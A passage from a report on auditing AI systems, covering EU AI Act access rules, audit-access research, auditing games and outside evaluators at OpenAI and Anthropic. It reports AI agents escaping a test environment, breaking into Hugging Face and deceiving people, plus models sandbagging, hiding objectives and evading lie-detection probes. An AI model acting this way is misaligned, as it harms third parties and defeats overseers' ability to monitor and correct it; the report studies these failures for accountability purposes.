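| Public | No, only the database entry | No | No | No |

Market surveillance authorities have the widest access. Article 74 gives them access to the vendor's documentation and its training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate. They may read the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other tests and checks have proved insufficient. An authority could demand much of what journalists struggled to get from Rotterdam. The delivery company, like Barcelona's employment agency, has no general right to see how its vendor's software ranks people.

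Article 77 gives bodies such as national equality agencies their own right to information, because officials at a market surveillance authority may not know much about discrimination. Before the 2026 amendments, these bodies could request documents under the Act directly from a company. Now they must go through the market surveillance authority, which has to get the documents from the company if necessary and reply without undue delay. Companies gain a single point of contact, but a slow or understaffed authority could delay a discrimination inquiry. Equality bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly. If the documents don't settle the matter, equality bodies can ask the authority to organise a test of the system.

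The AI Office, part of the Commission, is generally responsible instead of a national authority when one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as when the developer of a chatbot also sells a hiring assistant. The amendments let the AI Office inspect premises, appoint independent auditors and order a company to preserve documents.

### What public registers reveal

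The entry in the EU database is the only one of these records that everyone can read. For the CV tool, it must give the intended purpose, a brief description of the data the tool uses and how it works, and the countries where it is on sale. The vendor must also upload the instructions for use, which could be the most useful part of the entry because they should describe the tool's performance for particular groups "when appropriate". Unlike New York's published audits, the entry does not have to include selection rates. Entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see.

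Existing registers suggest that such entries may contain little. Peljto and colleagues turned the goals of a proposal for a German national register into a checklist and used it to assess two German platforms from the outside. One of them, which lists systems in public administration, had 115 in use in May 2026 and another 205 that agencies were planning or retiring. Its fields for data protection impact assessments were empty for every system the researchers analysed, and agencies gave no public reason. The platform gives each system's risk class but not the assessment behind it.

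The second platform lists 1,305 projects without describing their risks, though it is mainly a showcase for research and industry. Neither platform generally provides information on training data or how developers tested their systems. These specific gaps are more informative than the overall scores because the checklist gives a missing logo the same weight as a missing assessment of fundamental rights.

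Registration is voluntary on the platform for public administration but will be compulsory in the EU database, which should therefore be more complete. Still, the empty fields show that asking for an assessment doesn't produce one unless somebody checks the entries.

Peljto and colleagues also review a 2024 study of Dutch registers by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. Oversight bodies and campaigners told her the information was of limited use to them. However, registering a system made officials think about whether it was justified and what its legal basis was. A register could therefore prevent some harms even if few outsiders read it.

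The EU database should at least make exemptions easier to count than they are in New York. If a vendor decides that a tool in a high-risk field poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs to a standard format, it must register the tool as exempt. The CV-scoring tool can't qualify, because the exemption excludes systems that build profiles of people. The 2026 amendments removed the short summary of the vendor's reasons from the public entry. The vendor must still write its reasons down, but only authorities can ask for them.

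### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as hiring, credit and welfare. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the postponement. A vendor that follows an official EU standard is presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. Without a standard, the vendor has to work out for itself what counts as an "appropriate" level of traceability in a log. In July 2026, the regulation still described the standards as delayed, and it requires the Commission to ensure that standards and guidance are ready in time for the new dates.

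The duty to report serious incidents formally began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and because of the postponement, the rules that define those systems for hiring or credit do not apply until December 2027. Until then, the duty probably has little practical effect in those areas.

Older systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer. If the vendor had put its CV tool on the market in November 2027 instead of January 2028, it would not have to write the technical file unless it later changed the design significantly. It could keep selling the same model to new customers. Vendors and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but tools that private employers use have no such deadline. The exception might discourage a vendor from correcting a biased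 model, since a large enough correction would bring the whole system under the Act.

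## How much an auditor needs to see

Under the AI Act, even authorities may read a vendor's source code only as a last resort. Companies resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets, personal data and security weaknesses. Researchers disagree about how much an auditor misses without that access, and some have begun to measure it.

### The case for black-box access as a minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur compare what an auditor could learn from a system's training data, its training procedure, its "skeleton" (the structure of the model without the trained weights) and the finished model. They assume that an audit must reach a conclusion about one particular system. The same training data can produce many models, depending on the settings and on chance, and those models may differ in accuracy and fairness. The same is true of a training procedure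 or a skeleton. Only the finished model determines how the system behaves, so a meaningful audit needs at least black-box access to it.

Black-box tests also have practical advantages. They reveal little about the design, and the auditor can reuse them when the developer replaces the model. She can run them before launch, on cases that have not yet arisen. A recruiter who knows about a test can give false answers. Cen and Alur, by contrast, expect an AI system's answers in an audit to match its behaviour in use, but this assumption is the weakest part of their case.

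Cen and Alur do not claim that black-box access is always enough. It cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and courts often care about both. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists did not find until 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur think that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company reconsider the weights.

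### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much further access the auditor needs. The auditor sets a standard, for instance that men's and women's selection rates may differ by at most five percentage points. She chooses a presumption, which she will keep unless the evidence contradicts it, and decides what risk of wrongly rejecting it she will accept. She also states her assumptions, such as which population the applicants come from. She can then work out what evidence could overturn the presumption and request the access needed to get it.

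An auditor who presumes that a tool complies unless the data show otherwise rewards the employer for handing over little data. Requiring the employer to prove compliance gives it a reason to hand over more. Suppose the tool complies if its selection rates for men and women differ by less than five percentage points, and the employer supplies data on 100 men and 100 women, of whom the tool selected 20 men and 18 women. The observed gap is two points, but with so few people the true gap could easily be more than five. The tool passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the employer has to prove it. With 2,000 people of each sex and the same selection rates, the employer could prove at the 5% significance level that the gap is below five points.

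Cen and Alur use this reasoning to criticise New York City's rules on hiring tools, which call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant". A result is significant only if it rejects a presumption. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair, and it is, collecting more data will not produce a significant result that confirms it. Because the law concerns outcomes, they see no clear need for more than black-box access to calculate New York's impact ratios, provided the auditor knows the mix of applicants. An audit of whether a model has properly "forgotten" someone's personal data may require more access.

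### The case for looking inside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss rare failures or behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Outputs also don't show which part of a system produced them, so an auditor cannot study a model separately from the filter that screens its answers. Asking a language model to explain an answer helps little, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached it.

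White-box access offers other kinds of evidence. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Test conversations can reveal this habit but can't rule it out. If she examined the model's activations and found that they did not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, she would have stronger evidence that the model does not pander to either group. An auditor who can train the model further can also look for harmful abilities that its developers tried to remove.

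Casper and colleagues call access to documents, code, training data and internal test results "outside-the-box access". An auditor who knows which tests the company ran can run different ones. If she knows that an unrepresentative group labelled the training data, she can look for biases that group might have introduced. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

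To prevent leaks, auditors could run their analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. They could also work at the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement, as Brundage and colleagues proposed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear facilities in a similar way. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. But they acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to build an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a thorough audit.

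Both groups want auditors to see more when the question requires it, so they disagree less than the title of the second paper suggests. They differ mainly over the starting point. Cen and Alur doubt that anyone can audit AI on a large scale if each audit has to be tailored to a system's internal workings. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results. How much an auditor needs to see depends largely on what they are looking for. They can measure a difference in average selection rates from a system's outputs, and more outputs make the measurement more precise, but a rare failure or a deliberate deception may not show up in the outputs.

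### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested the question experimentally in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They simulated auditors with different resources and measured how well they did. Each simulated auditor was a small neural network, called a "probe", that the researchers trained on examples with known answers and then tested on new ones.

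The researchers varied three resources: access to the model, data, and computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind that output, and further levels added the activations of hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers measured data by the number of queries or replies available to the probe, and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe. They trained 64 probes for each combination, using different random draws.

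| | Fairness gap | False reports | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per classifier | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

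They then drew lines connecting the combinations of queries and access that performed equally well, like contour lines on a map. If one line joins "many queries, little access" to "few queries, much access", an auditor can make up for limited access by running more queries. If extra access never improves performance, the auditor doesn't need it for that task.

The probe had to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. Each classifier took five inputs, including group membership, and learned from artificial data. The researchers trained some classifiers to shrink the gap and others to widen it.

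A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points, as long as the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. With 100 queries and a large probe, the final predictions alone gave a fairly accurate estimate.

The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs. Suppose a model approves about half of each group, and an auditor estimates the gap by subtracting one observed approval rate from the other. With five people in each group, she will be wrong by about 25 percentage points on average. With 50 in each group, the average error falls to about eight points. Seeing the activations for the same people does not make her sample larger.

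However, access in this experiment meant seeing activations, not having the weights. An auditor with the weights would gain more queries as well as more access, because she could run the model on as many people as she liked. Goyal and colleagues leave access to weights for later research.

**Detecting false reports.** The researchers simulated a developer who sometimes reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. They chose substitutes that would look plausible. They scored the probes by AUC, which here is the chance that a probe gives a false report a higher suspicion score than an honest one.

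Probes given only the classifier's final decision did no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, bringing the AUC to about 0.69. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it preserves more information about that input. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but mainly when the probe had access to the model's internals. Larger probes rarely did better.

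This result undermines the assumption that a black-box audit shows how a system behaves in use, which holds only if the company reports the system's real answers. Cen and Alur had themselves listed manipulation as an unsolved problem. Access to internals doesn't fully protect an auditor either, because a dishonest company could invent the activations. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing an answer, but they did not test it.

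The third experiment tested lie detection on versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The data came from Liars' Bench, an existing collection of honest and dishonest replies. The model first received an instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A user then asked whether a simple statement was true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table shows the average AUC across the four models for the largest probe.

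| What the probe could see | 100 replies | 560 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Text, word probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Text, word probabilities and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

An auditor could trade some of these resources for others. A probe given word probabilities did as well with 560 replies as a text-only probe did with 1,800. But more replies could not fully replace a hidden layer. Probes given 3,000 replies and no hidden layers had an average AUC of 0.90, while those given one hidden layer and 100 replies reached 0.92. Access to five more layers added little, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the AUC.

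The value of access also depended on the model. With 3,000 replies and a small probe, the text alone gave an AUC of 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, so full access could add much more for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more replies could make up for missing hidden layers. If a rule set the necessary access based on tests of Gemma, an auditor of Mistral could have too little.

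The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, users who stated a harmful purpose asked multiple-choice questions, and the models lied by choosing a different answer from their usual one. On these lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more data often made the probes worse at detecting new kinds of lies. The probes may have partly learned to recognise when a model has been instructed to deceive, rather than lying in general. An auditor who doesn't know what form of deception to expect should not rely on the 0.99 figure.

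These experiments suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on the task. They do not show how much of one kind of access can replace another in a form that a regulator could write into a rule. Classifiers with five inputs and artificial data are much simpler than a real credit or hiring model, and only one task used large language models. Some comparisons use the best of the 64 probes, which an auditor could not identify in advance. Other methods might also achieve more with the same resources.

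Goyal and colleagues also did not test documents, logs or training data as resources, although they suggest that others could, so their results give no estimate of how many queries a datasheet or decision log would save. Records may matter most for questions that their tasks do not include, such as why a gap exists and who knew about it.

### Games with a hidden answer

Another way to test auditors is to plant a fault in a model and see who finds it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an auditing game in 2025, using a language model trained to pursue a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, auditors with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team with only black-box access did not. This result supports the argument for deeper access, but the successful auditors had both the weights and the training data, so it does not show which mattered more.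 One team's failure is also weak evidence that black-box methods do not work.

Later experiments had more mixed results. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They taught the behaviours through example conversations or invented documents describing the model, then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour.

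The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools had a second AI model write a wide variety of prompts and collect the answers, which raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three were black-box tools, though they relied on more control over the format of prompts than an ordinary chat window allows.

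Tools that examined or altered the models' internal workings helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, meant to make the models more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes used a tool too little, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to guess correctly from the evidence. A more capable investigator might get more from the same access. The agent never received the training data, so the study does not rule out that access to this data was what helped the successful teams in 2025.

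The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, led a harder game about "sandbagging", which is when a model hides its abilities during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five language models. Two underperformed on purpose, and three were harmless but had odd habits designed to mislead investigators. A second team had to tell the two kinds apart without knowing how the first team had trained them.

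After 160 person-hours of black-box tests and analysis of the models' activations, the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models, after which they classified two of the five correctly. The activations were more informative than the conversations but also produced false alarms.

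Training a model on one correct answer to a test question restored the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models. It also improved some of the harmless ones, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training to remove possible sandbagging, but found it less reliable for detecting sandbagging. The game involved one team of investigators and an opponent trying to fool them, so the scores do not show how often an ordinary audit would fail. The investigators also had no training records, which might have explained the harmless models' odd habits, although a developer who wanted to deceive an auditor could falsify such records.

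### What X's published code revealed

Companies often guard access to their source code most closely, but the social media company X has published much of the code that selects posts for its users' "For You" feeds. When it first did so in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, November 2026) reported how much an outsider could learn from a major update to the code from September 2025.

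Because the code has about 615,000 lines, the auditors started with the finished feed and traced each decision back to the parts of the program and the data that produced it, instead of reading all the code. They had to stop at 13 points where the published code ended.

| Question | What the code showed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| How old can a post be? | A 48-hour limit in the main ranking process | Nothing |
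| Which reactions does X reward? | 30 weights for predicted reactions, all zero by default | The values X uses |
| Do paying users get more reach? | Whether an author has a paid checkmark is an input to the ranking model | The model and how much the checkmark counts |
| What does X treat as spam? | An optional filter for posts that Grok, X's language model, labels as spam | The model, its instructions and the definition of spam |
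| Do a post's politics affect its rank? | Grok's label of left, right or neutral, which no released ranking code uses | Whether other services use the label |

An auditor could therefore use the code to answer some questions about how X had designed the feed, but few about how strong any effect was. Cen and Alur had used the 2023 release as an example of access to a skeleton, which helps an auditor understand a system's structure but cannot establish how it behaves. Bekavac and Mayer found that Grok made the problem worse. In 2023, researchers could see the structure of the program that classified abusive posts. In the 2025 code, some of those classifications come from Grok, a language model whose instructions and weights X has not released.

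Auditors can also misread published code. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Traces of such boosts remain in the 2025 release, but in code that no longer runs. Anyone who searched for them without checking whether that code still ran could have reported an old practice as current. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings in disused code, which they would have counted as further dead ends if they hadn't checked whether the code was in use.

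### Whether the published code is the code in use

Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether X was running the code they had audited. They could establish which parts of the published code connected to one another, but not which parts were active on X's servers or with what settings. Musk promised in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the public copy has had only two substantial updates since its first release. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the rewritten version that X published separately in January 2026.

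An auditor with more authority could test whether the disclosed model was the one used to make decisions. At a bank, she could take a random sample of past applications from the operational log, run them through the disclosed model, and compare the results with the scores the bank had issued. If the scores matched, she would have good evidence that the bank had used that model for those decisions. A mismatch could mean that the bank had disclosed the wrong version or that someone had changed the log. She could rule out some tampering by checking the log against letters applicants received at the time. Comparing a fingerprint of the disclosed file with one from the live system would be quicker, but she would need to take the second fingerprint herself or trust the bank to choose the right file.

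This method would be harder to apply to X. Grok labels each post once and X stores the label, but running Grok again on the same post might produce a different label. An auditor who had Grok's weights and instructions might therefore still be unable to reproduce a past decision. She would also need the stored labels and the settings in use when the decision was made.

Bekavac and Mayer suggest obtaining settings and logs through the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request non-public data from large platforms. They would combine these with tests of what real or simulated users see. They also want X to publish a new version of the code whenever it changes the live system, so that auditors can say which period their findings cover.

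## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Bekavac and Mayer could read only the code that X chose to publish. In 2026, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude) let a few outsiders work inside their companies, read internal data and question staff. Most of these outsiders came from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. They saw much more than the public could, but the companies kept the right to remove confidential material from the evaluators' reports.

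### Two warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. In July, some of them left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The dates below come from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

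| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that models under test are getting out of their test environment |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises a second alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11 to 13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems |
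| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

OpenAI therefore did not learn what its agents had done until a week after the attack peaked, 12 days after the main part of it began, and nearly eight weeks after the first warning in May. The victim knew about the breach before OpenAI did.

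People read both early warnings. One team saw the problem in May, and in June the staff on call looked at the alert and decided they didn't need to stop. The last of the five conditions for records to help, that someone acts on the finding, was not met. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", though only with the benefit of hindsight. That qualification is reasonable up to a point, because a test of hacking skills is bound to produce activity that looks suspicious. But the company could have decided beforehand that any escape would stop the test until a named person allowed it to restart. The staff on call would then have had less to judge in the middle of an expensive experiment.

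OpenAI later paused some model work and delayed the release of its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also said publicly that it now monitors its agents' written reasoning and tool use more closely. An AI system's own activity can make its logs unreliable, so investigators need copies that the system cannot change.

### Six days on site

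OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They talked to staff and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the "chain of thought", the text in which a model reasons about what to do next. They could not query the main model, an unreleased research prototype.

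OpenAI had the right to remove information from the investigators' report before publication. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They published the 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page account.

The transcripts let the investigators dispute the usual press explanation of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nobody could have settled the question by testing the models afterwards, because a model may behave differently in another test, and its later explanation of its motives may be wrong. But the investigators had no access to the prototype, so they couldn't check their own explanation by changing the circumstances and running the agents again.

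Their scope also left out much of what happened. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Redwood Research, which published the same report, gives the dates as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the warning in May and the week after the attack when OpenAI still didn't know about it. The investigators also studied only the agents' conduct, not the employees'. The public has to rely largely on OpenAI to explain why it missed the warnings, which is the question that matters most for time to detection.

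The terms were still better than those METR had accepted two months earlier, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), a model that later turned out to have taken part in the attack. METR could send prompts to the model, including a version without its usual safeguards, and read its chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it wrote. METR published the evaluation on 26 June, the day before the second alert. An evaluator with this kind of access can test a model, but learns about the company's internal alerts only if the company chooses to mention them.

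### Why California's law did not require a report

A California law known as SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes three kinds. The first is accessing, altering or stealing a model's weights, when this leads to death or injury. The second is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

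The break-in at Hugging Face met none of these conditions, since nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage on that scale. It comes closer to a fourth kind of incident that developers must report, described in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, in which a model's deceptive behaviour increases catastrophic risk. The agents did behave deceptively in July. OpenAI could argue that deceiving people during a test of hacking skills did not make such a catastrophe more likely, though a regulator might disagree.

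A duty to report would not have helped OpenAI find the breach, because the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident. The developer then has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the text of the law at CounselStack. OpenAI would have had until 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. The EU's deadline for serious incidents has the same weakness.

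A lower reporting threshold might have helped more. If developers had to report every escape from a test environment, the 15 days would have started in late May, and California would have heard about the problem more than three weeks before the attack. But officials would also receive many reports of trivial escapes and might overlook a serious one, as the staff on call did.

Other parts of SB 53 apply even without an incident. Developers must send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and when they release a model, they must describe outsiders' role in assessing it. Employees may also take information about a developer to the state's attorney general. In a case like this one, an employee who had seen the warning in May could have informed the state before any official report arrived.

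### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic concerned a future risk. If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, new models may arrive faster than anyone can check that they are safe. METR wanted to know how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Claude, mostly to analyse data.

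Anthropic offered METR data that AI companies normally keep to themselves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a list that includes measurements from each stage of training, the computing power used in each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. METR also saw staffing figures and employee surveys. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

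METR's published argument centres on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many benchmark tests into one score. METR estimates that the best models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main calculation from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
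| The same data with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure of 1.4 may reflect earlier Anthropic scores that were too low, or other developers tuning their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. Most of this evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, so it may not apply to the less well-defined parts of research.

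Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. Including newer internal models made that argument hard to maintain. Even specialists had expected less acceleration. Greenblatt, the Redwood scientist who investigated the Hugging Face breach, had predicted that research would speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

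### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on what was missing.

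METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know that some was withheld. In New York, by contrast, nobody can tell how many bias audits employers have left unpublished. But METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can follow the calculation from the index and disagree with METR's choices. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasons for thinking that research could keep accelerating. Whether it could is probably the most important question for anyone deciding what to do next.

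METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant. Readers therefore have to trust both METR's honesty and its judgement in interpreting evidence they can't see.

The redactions at OpenAI in August were much lighter. The difference may be due more to the subject than to the companies. Investigators can describe how agents behaved in an incident without revealing how to train a better model, but a study of what makes research faster consists largely of information that competitors would want.

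### Anthropic's own risk reports

METR also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about itself. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its current models automating research was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Part of the argument relied on a survey of employees who used the model. METR considered the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Its earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". If only ten people took part, that one entry would be a tenth of the evidence. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, long before it fully replaced researchers.

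METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. Without that later evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. A reader who checked only whether Anthropic was right would have missed the weakness in its argument, and that weakness could lead to a wrong answer about the next model.

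Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published a second review that took them into account and kept the original alongside it, so readers could see what the company had changed after criticism. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the survey. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

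The next risk report, published in August, was 186 pages long and covered February to July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic revealed in the report that one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap concerning known types of chemical and biological weapons. The company took eleven months to notice it, so keeping detailed records of safeguards doesn't ensure that a company will quickly notice when one isn't fully working.

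Anthropic told the public that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It also reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR received a private version of the same report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. The private version was less definite about the speedup. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

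The public statement was not false, since it matched Anthropic's best guess and the company thought its estimate might be too high. But readers could easily take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Knowing that Anthropic was unsure whether its figure was above or below two would probably not help a competitor train a better model.

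The missing uncertainty mattered because Anthropic has set itself thresholds for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but said the models might plausibly already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 12 weeks after the public version of Anthropic's report. Cotra went further than her colleagues in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. She read their assessment and Anthropic's safety policy as implying that the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

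### Four assessors at OpenAI

In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The table compares these terms with those of the three earlier exercises.

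| Exercise | What the evaluators could use | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its chain of thought, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve METR's text |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, conversations with staff | OpenAI could redact, and the investigators reported whether it had removed anything important |
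| Anthropic's research speed, August to October | Eleven weeks of work, internal data, about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact, and METR could report that it had |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Agreeing on the scope in advance protects both sides, because the assessor knows what it may see and the company knows what it will disclose. But it works badly for harms nobody expected. An assessor whose agreement covers one kind of test may find a sign of trouble in another team's logs and have no right to investigate it. The Hugging Face investigation had this problem, because the dates it covered excluded the first warning.

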